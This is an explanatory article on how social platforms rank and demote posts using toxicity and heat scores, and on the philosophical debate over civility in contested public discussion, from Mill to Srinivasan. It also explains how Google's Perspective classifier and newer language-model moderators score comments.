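# Ranking for Civility: How Toxicity and Heat Scores Affect Contested Public Debate

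## How platforms decide what is seen, and why they measure civility

Civility ranking is the use of software judgements about tone or conflict to decide how prominently a website shows what its users write. Social networks, discussion forums and comment sections receive far more posts than any visitor can read, so software scores each post and shows the highest scorers first. This ranking largely determines who sees a post. Many operators now base the score partly on whether a post reads as rude or whether the discussion around it has turned hostile. A post that does badly on such a measure usually stays on the site, but few people see it. The same software ranks posts on everyday subjects such as cooking and on contested topics, meaning subjects of public importance on which large groups disagree strongly. Most of the argument about civility ranking concerns its effect on contested topics.

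### From a pile of posts to a sorted list

Forum front pages are the simplest example of how platforms rank posts. The FAQ for Hacker News, a technology forum owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, says the site divides a story's points, which come mainly from readers' votes, by a power of the time since the story was submitted. The FAQ doesn't give the power, but if it were 2, a story with 100 points after two hours would score 25 and rank above a story with 300 points after ten hours, which would score 3. Comments within a thread are ranked the same way. User flags, anti-abuse software, moderators, and software that demotes "overheated discussions" also affect a story's rank, so the FAQ warns that it can't be worked out from votes and age alone.

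A social media feed is different for every reader. X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code for its main feed. According to the accompanying notes (X, 2026), the system first collects candidate posts from accounts the reader follows and from the rest of the site. A model then estimates how likely the reader is to like each post, reply to it, share it, and so on. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results for each post. This design is usually called engagement ranking. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute after Twitter's first code release in 2023 that most major platforms use it.

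The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the version of X's ranking system released in August 2026. The model makes about sixty estimates for each of a few thousand candidate posts. The system then adds up the estimates, giving a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators −234. It then adjusts the total, so that, for example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a post from a stranger keeps 75%. A separate check determines whether the reader may see each of the top 50 posts, and 35 reach the screen.

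The table below applies three of those weights to some invented estimates for a single reader.

| Post | Like (× 0.5) | Reply (× 5) | Report (× −234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 10% gives 0.050 | 1% gives 0.050 | 0.01% gives −0.023 | 0.077 |
| Argumentative post | 6% gives 0.030 | 5% gives 0.250 | 0.05% gives −0.117 | 0.163 |
| Argumentative post, report estimate doubled | 6% gives 0.030 | 5% gives 0.250 | 0.10% gives −0.234 | 0.046 |

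The argumentative post ranks above the calm one because readers are more likely to reply to it, although they are less likely to like it. If its estimated chance of being reported doubles from five in ten thousand to ten, it ranks below the calm one. A feed of this type therefore both rewards and penalizes argument, and a post's rank depends on small numbers that its author never sees. The weights multiply estimates of what one reader will do, not counts of what other people have already done, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes.

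The weights also change. Peter Mick, who reads each release of X's code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a likely "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Posts that readers might not welcome lost ground over those months without any change in X's rules about what people may say.

Platforms treat the replies beneath a post similarly. Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar format, first shows replies from accounts that the reader follows. It puts other replies behind an extra click if software classifies them as toxic.

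### Removal and demotion

A platform can demote a post instead of removing it, which leaves the post up but lowers its position or reach. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state's attorney general, lists several degrees of demotion. X can keep a post out of search results and trends, take it out of readers' timelines, push it down among the replies, or confine it to the author's profile page. The last option comes close to removal in practice, though anyone who visits the profile can still read the post.

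Platforms use demotion mainly for borderline posts. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe it as a response to posts that come close to breaking a platform's rules without clearly doing so, and they observe that nearly every major platform uses it. In an April 2023 statement, *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*, Twitter presented demotion as an option beyond leaving a post up or taking it down.

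A demoted post remains available, but few people look for it. Most search engine users stay on the first page of results, as *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) points out, and readers of feeds scroll only somewhat further. Grüning and Katsaros report on a 2022 trial in which Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, hid offensive comments by default and gave readers a switch to show them. Readers used the switch in under 1% of the cases where it appeared.

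Authors have trouble noticing when a platform demotes a post because, unlike a removed post, it stays where they left it, and the site usually sends no message. Replies may drop off, but that also happens when a post is dull or goes out late at night. Still, in a 2022 survey by Nicholas, cited in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), a fall in engagement was the most common way for users to conclude that a platform had secretly limited them (44%), followed by looking for the post from a second account (42%). Checking from a second account is better but far from reliable. X applies looser visibility rules to an author's followers than to strangers, so the system can drop a post from strangers' feeds while a follower who checks sees nothing wrong. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), a study of view counts on X, concludes that users often have little or no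 means of telling whether a restriction applies to them.

Readers also have trouble seeing how ranking affects them. *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which researchers reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week to show them more or less partisan hostility. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience.

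In August 2026, X started testing a tool called "Under the hood", which gives some users a monthly file of the labels that may have limited their reach. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) shows one of these files. The blogger had posted 383 times in July, and X had labelled two of the posts as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who did not follow the account. The file did not identify the two posts, and it covered a month that had already ended.

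### Why operators measure civility

One reason platforms measure civility is that engagement ranking can promote annoying posts. If replies raise a post's score and people reply to what annoys them, annoying posts will rise. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both lists mixed together. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

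Users rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones, although they slightly preferred the ranked list overall and Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking kept people on the site longer. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a couple of weeks under one version of the ranking system, so the exact effect sizes should not be assumed to hold for X today. But the comparison holds constant which accounts people follow, so the anger is hard to attribute to those choices.

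Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, described something similar in 2018. He wrote that wherever a company sets the limit on what it allows, engagement with a post tends to rise as the post nears that limit, even though users say afterwards that they dislike such material. Grüning and Katsaros cite the remark to explain why near-violations get so much attention. If he is right, stricter removal rules will not solve the problem, because the most engaging posts will be those just inside the new limit.

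Operators also believe that abuse drives people away. Bluesky (2026) writes in its transparency report for 2025 that a small share of users causes a disproportionate amount of the trouble, and that harassment and trolling discourage others from posting for fear of attack. In October 2025 it began hiding replies that its software classified as toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, and daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79%. The drop fits the company's view that users were seeing less abuse, but people cannot report replies they do not see, so reports would also have fallen this much if the software had hidden many harmless replies as well. Bluesky gives no comparison group. It says it kept the hidden replies accessible in case its software made mistakes.

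Platforms also have too many posts for people to read. Bluesky's users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, and about 3% of users sent in 9.97 million reports. Human moderators review the reports, but only software can check the posts before somebody complains. Much of what people report breaks no rule, and deleting all of it would be heavy-handed. Of 1.99 million harassment reports, 1.86 million fell into a leftover category, partly because Bluesky changed its labels during the year and partly because the behaviour was merely rude or unkind.

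Small forums have the same problem. In February 2024, the Hacker News moderator known as dang said, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that he thought spam was an easier problem than "lame and/or mean comments by otherwise good users" who do not realize what they are doing. Banning good users for an occasional bad comment is a poor remedy, and moving the comment down the page penalizes them much less.

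To rank posts for civility automatically, an operator needs a number. A toxicity score rates the wording of a text. The best-known source is Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, which estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave the discussion. In a second trial, Nextdoor hid everything that scored 0.70 or more. Heat signals are based on what people do, regardless of wording. Hacker News's software for overheated discussions uses such signals, and X ranks accounts partly by who has blocked or muted them, according to its *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*. Other measures reward constructive wording or approval from people who usually disagree with each other; ranking by that sort of approval is known as bridging-based ranking. All of these numbers are proxies for the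 good discussion an operator actually wants.

### What a penalty on heat might cost

If a site lowers the ranking score of every heated discussion, and people get angrier about war or abortion than about keyboards, the average discussion of war will drop further than the average discussion of keyboards. This happens even if the software measures heat perfectly and nobody at the company has an opinion about war. More generally, if important disputes are more heated than trivial ones, a penalty on heat will push important disputes further down the ranking.

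False positives, acceptable posts that the system treats as toxic or heated, are a further problem. Better software could reduce them, but it would not reduce the loss just described.

How much the loss matters depends on how the heated post would have ranked without the penalty. In the table above, the argumentative post started with about twice the calm one's score because it drew replies. A penalty that only cancels this advantage returns contested topics to roughly where they would be in a newest-first list. A forum that ranks by votes gives no bonus for replies, so a penalty on heat there is a net loss for contested topics.

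*Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, a 2014 thread started by the user edwintorok, includes the complaint that Hacker News's ranking tends to penalize stories on social issues. A reply on behalf of the site's operators denied this. It said the software took no account of social issues, apart from a few temporary measures against repetitive follow-up stories, one of which had once weakly penalized stories about the NSA, the American surveillance agency. The reply attributed most of the effect to users flagging stories and to software that detects organized voting. The denial may well be accurate, but flags from annoyed readers can sink a topic even if no rule mentions it.

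The opposing argument is that abuse silences people too. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* cites a Pew survey finding that nearly half of Americans had experienced online harassment by 2021, and PEN America, a free-expression organization, wants platforms to reduce people's exposure to abuse. Someone who expects a pile-on for writing about immigration may write about something else. If contested topics attract the most abuse, they will also lose the most participants when a site leaves the abuse in place. The premise behind the worry that civility ranking demotes important topics therefore also supports civility ranking. The dispute is over whether the ranking or the abuse suppresses more debate.

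The second loss, the comments people decide not to write, is harder to count than demoted posts because nobody has a record of them. One way to look for it is to hide abuse from some users and see whether they begin to say more. Nextdoor did this in trials of 100,000 people each, and even when the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, the number of posts and comments did not rise. But Nextdoor's members join under their real names and talk to their neighbours, so the result may not apply to sites where strangers argue under pseudonyms.

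## The arguments for and against civility rules in public debate

Long before ranking software existed, people argued over whether abuse or rules against abuse silenced more people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave reasons on both sides in 1859, at the end of the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He was answering people who would permit any opinion as long as its holder expressed it temperately. Civility rules like this one restrict the manner of speech but not the opinion.

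### Mill's objections

Mill's first objection is that nobody can say where fair discussion ends. If the test is whether the people under attack take offence, they will take it whenever the attack is "telling and powerful". They will see an opponent as intemperate if he shows some feeling while pressing them on a point they can't answer. A rule based on offence therefore penalizes strong arguments as well as rudeness. The objection also applies to toxicity scores, because they predict how readers will react. It is weaker if the people whose ratings train the software have no stake in the dispute, but such people are hard to find on a contested topic.

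He also thought bad manners were a lesser offence than arguing sophistically, suppressing facts or misrepresenting the other side, which he considered the gravest faults in controversy. He thought people commit these faults so often in good faith that it is rarely fair to blame them. An insult is visible in the wording of a post, but spotting a suppressed fact takes knowledge of the subject, so a civility rule is easiest to enforce against the faults that mislead readers least.

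Mill's last objection is that condemning invective in practice burdens dissenters. He would have had more sympathy with complaints about invective if anyone had proposed to forbid it to both sides. In his experience, people objected only when someone used it against the prevailing opinion, and praised the "honest zeal" of those who used it against dissenters. Dissenters were few and had hardly anyone to defend them. They could get a hearing only through "studied moderation of language", and lost ground whenever they departed from it.

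Mill's complaint is about selective enforcement, so software that scores wording without regard to side might be the equal prohibition that he said nobody wanted. If dissenters do write more carefully, an even-handed filter would fall mostly on the majority. But a filter that looks even-handed could easily be selective against dissenters, if its makers train it on the majority's idea of rudeness or if it relies on reports from users who outnumber the dissenters. Researchers would have to measure a filter's effects to know which of these happens.

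Mill wanted the law to restrain neither side and left it to public opinion to judge each speaker by the circumstances of the case. Ranking doesn't fit well into either category. A company's software isn't law, but it applies one general rule to millions of posts without considering the circumstances of any of them.

### Who sounds reasonable

The political scientist Lynn Sanders took the worry about weaker speakers further in *Against Deliberation* (1997), which criticizes deliberative democracy, the theory that good collective decisions depend on citizens reasoning together as well as voting. Levine, a scholar of civic life, quotes the main passages on his blog. Sanders describes deliberation as a request for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem", and says that it implicitly excludes talk that is impassioned or extreme, or that serves a particular interest.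 Citizens who already speak in the approved way therefore appear to be better democrats. She adds that people never state their prejudice in a discussion as a bad reason that somebody could refute, so some speakers go unheard however well they argue. If she is right, telling those speakers to write more calmly takes away their usual way of speaking without getting them a better hearing.

In *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, Chambers (2007) explains that the political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, where people are absent from a debate, from internal exclusion, where they are present but unstated expectations about proper speech reduce the weight of what they say. Demoting a post closely resembles internal exclusion, since its author can still take part but goes largely unheard.

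Young doubted that a neutral way of speaking exists. Dispassionate speech can hide self-interest, and the groups accused of lacking neutrality have mostly been the less powerful ones. She also thought that passion and metaphor help a speaker reach a particular audience, whose needs a detached speaker may overlook. She asked people to hear out any style of speech, but only if it was meant to "reach a solution to collective problems", which a harassment campaign is not.

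Protest is a harder case, because protesters may want a solution and still refuse to discuss it on the terms offered. Young (2001), in *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy*, noted that democratic theorists seldom think about marches, boycotts and occupations. According to Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, Young concluded that democracy needs both deliberation and activism, although the two "cannot usually occur together". Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defended deliberation against her and challenged activists in return. A town council can deliberate indoors while protesters chant in the street, but a feed puts both in one list, where a single scoring rule for tone will favour the council.

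Levine takes Sanders's concerns seriously, and reports that many of the activists from poorer countries whom he and Rose Marie Nierras studied felt them acutely. But he notes that powerful people also avoid giving reasons. An autocrat can say "Because I said so", and opponents of authoritarian governments have long demanded reasons from their rulers. He thinks Sanders's worry applies best to bodies such as American juries, where advantaged people tend to prevail. His reply defends reason-giving well but calm less well, since people can demand reasons in a furious post or evade a question in a polite one.

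### Anger as a response to injustice

In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Srinivasan (2018) gives a more radical defence of heated speech. The paper opens with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative American editor William F. Buckley. Buckley agreed that the treatment of black Americans was dreadful but warned that anger about it would only hurt them. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique of anger and finds versions of it from the Stoics onwards.

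She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes things worse for the angry person, but argues that it can still be apt, meaning a fitting response to how things are. For anger to be apt, a real moral wrong must have occurred, the person must know of it and be angry because of it, and the anger must be in proportion. Lifelong fury at a friend's white lie about your cooking would be out of proportion. In her view, apt anger has a value of its own. It is a way of appreciating an injustice, somewhat as people appreciate beauty, and it calls on others to see the injustice too. Victims of injustice must often choose between apt anger and their own interests, and she calls having to make that choice a further wrong, "affective injustice".

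The obvious reply is that people may feel as angry as they like so long as they write calmly. Srinivasan answers that for most people, raising one's voice is part of being angry, and that separating the two takes long training. She thinks the same applies to rhetoric, and that for Baldwin or Malcolm X, getting angry involved finding stinging words. This seems less convincing for online posts than for speech, because somebody at a keyboard can wait an hour and delete the insult. Srinivasan and Law (2025), in *The Aptness of Anger*, an interview that shares its title with the original paper, discuss nonviolent movements that teach their members such control. Srinivasan thinks this control is essential to political success, though very hard to practise.

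In the same interview she stresses that much anger isn't apt. She says that some Trump voters are angry about losing a kind of America that nobody was entitled to, and that others are angry about real economic insecurity but blame the wrong people. Many readers would judge these cases differently. This is a problem for platforms because whether anger is apt depends on what happened and who was responsible, and those are often the points in dispute. If two people post the same furious sentence, each about a different reported police killing, and one of the killings never took place, software can't distinguish the posts by their wording.

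### The case for civility

Mill also makes the best argument for restraint. He wrote that abuse on behalf of the prevailing opinion "really does deter people from professing contrary opinions", and deters others from listening to them. If he had to choose, he would have discouraged offensive attacks on unbelievers before those on religion, because unbelievers had few defenders in England in 1859.

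His reasoning explains why abuse can harm a debate more than the number of people it drives away would suggest. Suppose a thousand users support a popular policy and three oppose it. If three supporters stop posting because of insults, readers will still see the case for the policy many times, but if the three opponents stop, readers won't see the case against it at all. The opponents are also more likely to leave, since a thousand people can each send them one mild insult. The Nextdoor trials, in which hiding offensive comments did not lead people to write more, count somewhat against this argument. However, an average over 100,000 users could conceal a change among the few who attract most of the abuse.

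The political theorist Teresa Bejan defends a modest standard in *Mere Civility* (2017). Her model is Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who believed that most of his neighbours were damned and told them so, yet wanted to live alongside them and keep arguing. Mere civility is the minimum restraint, often grudging, needed to keep such people talking. It does not require warmth towards opponents or respect for their beliefs. Bejan distrusts more demanding versions because authorities have so often treated dissent itself as uncivil. Her standard rules out threats and pile-ons but allows people to say bluntly that the other side's creed is false and wicked. Perspective's definition of toxicity has a similar purpose, since it is also based on what makes people leave.

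Stricter rules can also be justified in the right setting. Estlund (2001), in *Deliberation Down and Dirty*, compares two meetings. In the first, which is imaginary, a New England town discusses whether to pay for school sports uniforms. Everyone has a fair chance to speak, so shouting out of turn is wrong. The second was the US government's "International Town Meeting" about bombing Iraq, held at Ohio State University in February 1998. The government chose the venue and the only broadcaster, CNN, and the organizers screened the audience and the speakers. Protesters got in with forged passes, chanted and interrupted. One said that if officials won't listen to politeness, "you've just got to be rude", and Estlund agrees.

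He argues that civility is partly meant to serve truth. Orderly discussion deserves protection because it tends to lead to better decisions, and it stops doing so when one side secretly controls the floor. In his view, the protesters were excused because the organizers had presented a controlled event as an open one, and bias alone would not have been enough. Even then, some limits on the protesters' conduct remain, though they are wider.

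For ranking, this suggests that a strict rule on tone is easiest to defend on a site where calm posts about the same subject get a fair hearing. If the site buries those too, its angry users are in a position closer to that of the Ohio protesters. But Estlund is writing about what citizens owe each other and expressly sets aside enforcement, so a site operator can't cite him to justify demoting posts.

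Another argument for civility rules is that speaking time and room at the top of a feed are limited. Someone who shouts out of turn takes time from the next speaker, and an angry post ranked high pushes another post lower. There is also evidence that anger harms judgement. Paytas (2022) notes that it can impair decision-making, although an outburst can also help a loved one understand the harm they have done. Srinivasan quotes the philosopher Glen Pettigrove on psychological studies in which anger distorted people's moral judgements about unrelated matters, and she accepts that anyone defending anger must count this against it.

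### Rudeness and intolerance

Much of this dispute becomes clearer once rudeness is kept separate from a more serious fault. Incivility is a rude or disrespectful tone, whatever the content. Intolerance is content that denies people or groups equal standing or rights, however polite the wording. Compare two invented comments:

- "I wish our Roma neighbours well, but I do feel that they should not be allowed to vote."
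- "This budget is garbage, and the clowns on the council who wrote it should resign."

The first comment is polite but intolerant. The second is rude, but demanding that officials resign over a budget is ordinary democratic politics. A rule about tone would demote only the second.

The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi drew an early version of this distinction in *Democracy Online* (2004), a study of 287 discussion threads in political newsgroups. She called bad manners "impoliteness" and reserved "incivility" for behaviour such as threatening democracy or attacking people's freedoms, which is close to what later writers call intolerance. Patrícia Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* (2022) analysed comments on Brazilian news stories. Rude comments tended to appear where people disagreed and engaged with each other's arguments, while intolerant ones were more common in like-minded discussions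 of minorities. The study covered one country and could not show that rudeness improves a discussion, but it suggests that a filter for rudeness will often affect real arguments.

A rule that demotes intolerance and ignores rudeness is no longer a civility rule, because it requires platforms to judge content. In the abortion debate, each side accuses the other of denying somebody's rights, so an operator enforcing the rule would have to decide which side was correct. Mill would have rejected such a rule, since he wanted full liberty to profess and discuss any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, "however immoral it may be considered". A rule about tone doesn't require the operator to make that decision, but it acts on rudeness, which is a less serious fault than intolerance.

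### When a demotion is a loss to debate

Mill feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than open quarrels. He thought that truth had a chance only if each side found advocates and readers listened to them. On this view, hiding an angry post does little damage if a calmer post nearby makes the same point. Sanders and Young give a reason to care about speakers as well as claims, because an argument can stay in view while the people it concerns disappear from the discussion. On these views, a demotion harms debate when it hides a claim or a speaker that readers could not find in a calmer post.

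Suppose a town is discussing a waste incinerator, and a ranking system demotes every comment that insults the council. Several residents have called the councillors liars for using an air-quality study from the wrong season. If other residents make the same point politely, readers lose only the insults. But one of the demoted comments might be from a former employee who says, with a lot of swearing, that the plant switches off its filters at night. If nobody else has mentioned this, the demotion hides the most important claim in the thread. Or the angry residents might be the only commenters who live next to the plant, in which case readers could still find the argument about the study but would no longer hear from the plant's neighbours.

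The calmer version has to appear where readers will see it. Few people look past the first page of results, so a version on the ninth page hardly counts.

Under this test, a classifier's accuracy does not determine its effect on debate. Readers may lose nothing from a false positive if ten similar posts remain, but they lose a great deal from the correct decision about the swearing employee. The share of posts on a topic that a platform demotes is also only a rough guide to the loss, because it doesn't measure what remained visible. Penalizing whole threads is more likely to cause a loss than penalizing single comments, because it demotes the calm replies along with the angry ones.

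The same reasoning applies to abuse that a platform leaves in place. If a pile-on drives the former employee off the site, readers lose the claim about the filters, just as they would if software had hidden it. However, the test does not measure unfairness to authors. A victim of injustice who has to sound calm to be read bears the burden that Srinivasan describes, even if readers miss nothing.

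## How toxicity classifiers score comments and lower their position

A ranking system demotes the swearing employee's comment because of its toxicity score, without any information about the incinerator. For most of the past decade, the standard source of such scores has been Perspective. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explains that when Perspective launched in 2017, many publishers had closed their comment sections because finding abuse took too much money and labour. Four years later, it was processing 500 million requests a day. The community editor of The New York Times credited it with letting the paper open about a third more articles to comments, according to Adnkronos' *Google's Jigsaw Announces Toxicity-Reducing API Perspective is Processing 500M Requests Daily*. Although its scoring was imperfect, Perspective allowed more public debate on those articles.

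### From raters to a score

Toxicity scores start with people rating how toxic they find comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe crowd workers rating 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". About 8% were rated toxic. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Jigsaw labels each comment with the fraction of raters who call it toxic, so a comment that 6 out of 10 raters call toxic gets the label 0.6.

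A model then learns to predict that fraction from the text alone. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training. First, the model learns how people write online by filling in stretches of text removed from billions of comments and web pages. Then it trains on 38 million comments that people have rated, most of them in English. For each comment it produces an estimate p, and training compares p with the raters' fraction y using the penalty −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The penalty is smallest when p equals y, so the best possible estimate for the comment above is 0.6. The model reads bytes instead of whole words, which makes misspellings and emoji less effective at hiding toxic language.

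The model estimates how readers will react to a comment, and no step in the process checks whether the comment is true or useful. A polite claim that a vaccine contains microchips should therefore get a lower toxicity score than an accurate account of a minister's lies that calls him a bastard.

A toxicity score may not estimate whether a comment will make readers leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters were allowed to call a comment toxic for either reason. They also cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which people spent less time on social media once researchers had removed toxic posts from their feeds. Toxic posts apparently keep some readers online and drive others away. It is safest to read the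 score as an estimate of how many raters would call a comment rude.

### Choosing a threshold

The score has no effect until an operator decides how to use it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of 17,280 Americans, gives an example of a comment that scores about 0.5, a complaint that neither American party is any good, ending with the hashtag "#BothPartiesSuck". A site with a threshold of 0.8 leaves this comment in place because it acts only when the model predicts that at least eight in ten raters would object. Even a comment that offends seven readers in ten can stay. A site with a threshold of 0.2 hides the same comment because two objectors in ten are enough, so it can also hide comments that three quarters of readers find acceptable.

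Operators have mostly chosen high thresholds. *Google Perspective API*, Discourse's manual for a forum plug-in, suggests warning authors at 0.85 and alerting moderators at about 0.9. A Coral Project plug-in for news comments rejects anything above 0.8 by default. Perspective's guidance for researchers was a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9, according to *Digital Guardians* (2025).

A threshold near 0.2 has some support in the 2021 survey, where the single threshold that best matched what participants wanted to see was somewhere between 0.18 and 0.49. Even that threshold matched their preferences poorly, with an accuracy of 0.37. Giving each participant a personal threshold raised the average accuracy to 0.68. The median personal threshold was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants the best match was 0, which hides every comment. The individual figures are rough because each person rated only 20 comments,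 many of which the researchers had picked because people disagreed about them. They still suggest that any threshold for a whole site will be wrong for many of its readers.

An operator can also subtract the toxicity score when ranking comments, without hiding any of them. The table below compares the options for two comments with invented vote totals.

| Rule | Comment with 10 points, toxicity 0.5 | Comment with 8 points, toxicity 0.1 | Result |
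|---|---|---|---|
| Hide at 0.8 or above | 10 | 8 | Ruder comment first |
| Hide at 0.2 or above | Hidden | 8 | Only the calmer comment visible |
| Subtract 6 × toxicity | 7 | 7.4 | Calmer comment first |

Subtraction penalizes comments scoring 0.79 and 0.81 almost equally, whereas a threshold of 0.8 penalizes only the second. Subtraction also lets a rude comment keep a high position if enough people vote for it. The 2021 survey found that Perspective tended to err by scoring acceptable comments too high, and concluded that such a tool suits re-ranking better than filtering. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against fully automated moderation because the models made too many errors. The New York Times and Reddit used Perspective to help moderators pick out comments for review, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*.

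All this assumes that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten raters would call the comment toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treats the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had adjusted them for that purpose, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) also reads 0.8 as about 80% of users. Hartmann and colleagues disagree because, they report, Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion not found in any real forum.

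The difference can be large. If 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in such a half-and-half collection are toxic, toxic comments are four times as likely as acceptable ones to get that score. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 8% of comments are toxic, which is 80 in every 1,000. Counting each of those 80 four times gives 320, against 920 acceptable comments, so only 26% of the comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic. If an operator hid every comment with that score, expecting 80% to be toxic, about three-quarters of the hidden comments would be acceptable.

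The survey supports the same conclusion. Among comments scoring 0.9 or more, Perspective's classification matched the participants' ratings in only 51% of cases. But the researchers counted a comment as toxic only if its median rating was "Moderately toxic" or worse, and a looser standard would have improved the match.

### What the words leave out

Perspective scores each short text by itself. The same words get the same score whoever wrote them and whoever they were for, and the model scores only the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

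Perspective can give harmless swearing a high toxicity score. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that it scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although every participant found the comment harmless. Of 100 comments that Perspective had badly overrated, 82% contained swearing that participants didn't mind. Of 100 that it had badly underrated, 39% were attacks on women, minorities and LGBTQ+ people, and 17% were political messages. It gave a comment calling Republicans a bunch of clowns 0.48, while participants gave it 0.75. Removing the spaces from an obscene phrase cut its score from 0.93 to 0.21.

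Quotation causes similar errors. Suppose a woman writes, "My landlord called me a stupid cow and told me to go back where I came from." A model that works from wording may score her comment almost as it would score the landlord's own words. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective mistook counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful posts) for hate. Such errors matter for public debate because a person describing abuse may be the only witness in the thread.

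Classifiers can also score polite insults too low. "How brave of you to have opinions about economics" is an insult, but it contains no rude word. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) describes a collection of 44,000 comments that Jigsaw worked on with the University of Oxford, labelled for faults such as sarcasm, condescension and dismissiveness.

Other comments can't be judged without the conversation. "You got exactly what you deserved" is kind in reply to news of a prize but cruel in reply to news of an injury. Jigsaw's *Research* summarizes a study in which showing raters the conversation changed their verdicts on a significant number of comments. Surprisingly, giving the same information to the classifiers of the time did not make them more accurate.

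Error rates depend on the material. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged posts that deserved it) with recall (the share of deserving posts that the system flagged). *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) chose the threshold that best matched human ratings of tweets and got an F1 of 0.63. In *Optimus* (2025), Perspective averaged 0.70 and classifiers built on a language model averaged 0.90. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of political incivility never rose above 0.33 at any threshold. The studies used different collections, so their scores don't show a trend, but the lowest scores come from the Congress study, which is the most relevant to contested topics. Some errors also affect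 particular dialects and groups more than others.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another system.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool and argues that researchers relied on it far beyond what anyone had shown it could do. It also criticizes Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a full record of the changes, a problem for sites as well as researchers. When Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A forum that kept its threshold at 0.8 could therefore have hidden a comment one year and shown an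 identical one the next.

Another criticism is that AI companies used Perspective both to filter toxic text out of language models' training data and to grade the trained models. The grading would not reveal errors Perspective made in the filtering. If language models now replace Perspective, they may repeat some of those errors.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can still study the tool. They reasonably caution that the amount of criticism Perspective received doesn't mean it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. Its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published far more about its model than its competitors did about theirs.

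### Language models with written rules

Discourse now encourages its forums to use general language models. The operator writes rules about what it allows, and the model reads each post together with those rules. A forum can state that swearing among friends is fine, or that people may quote abuse to report it, without paying anyone to rate thousands of new examples. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes Perspective's closure as part of a wider shift to this method, and warns that the method's weak point is ambiguity in the rules.

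Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested the method on 4,000 Bluesky posts, using a version of Bluesky's rules. They first labelled every post by hand, and judged that 27 posts in a random sample of 1,000 needed a warning label. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own labels contained no false positives but covered only 12% of the posts that needed one, for an F1 of 0.22.

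Fifteen false positives in a thousand is a good test result, but at that rate, the 1.41 billion posts that Bluesky's users wrote in 2025 would have produced about 21 million false positives. The labels also cover pornography and gore, so the error rate for rudeness alone could be higher or lower. Computing capacity is less of an obstacle, since one of the open models, Gemma 4, handled about 49 posts with images a minute. At that speed, about 55 copies could have kept up with Bluesky's average traffic.

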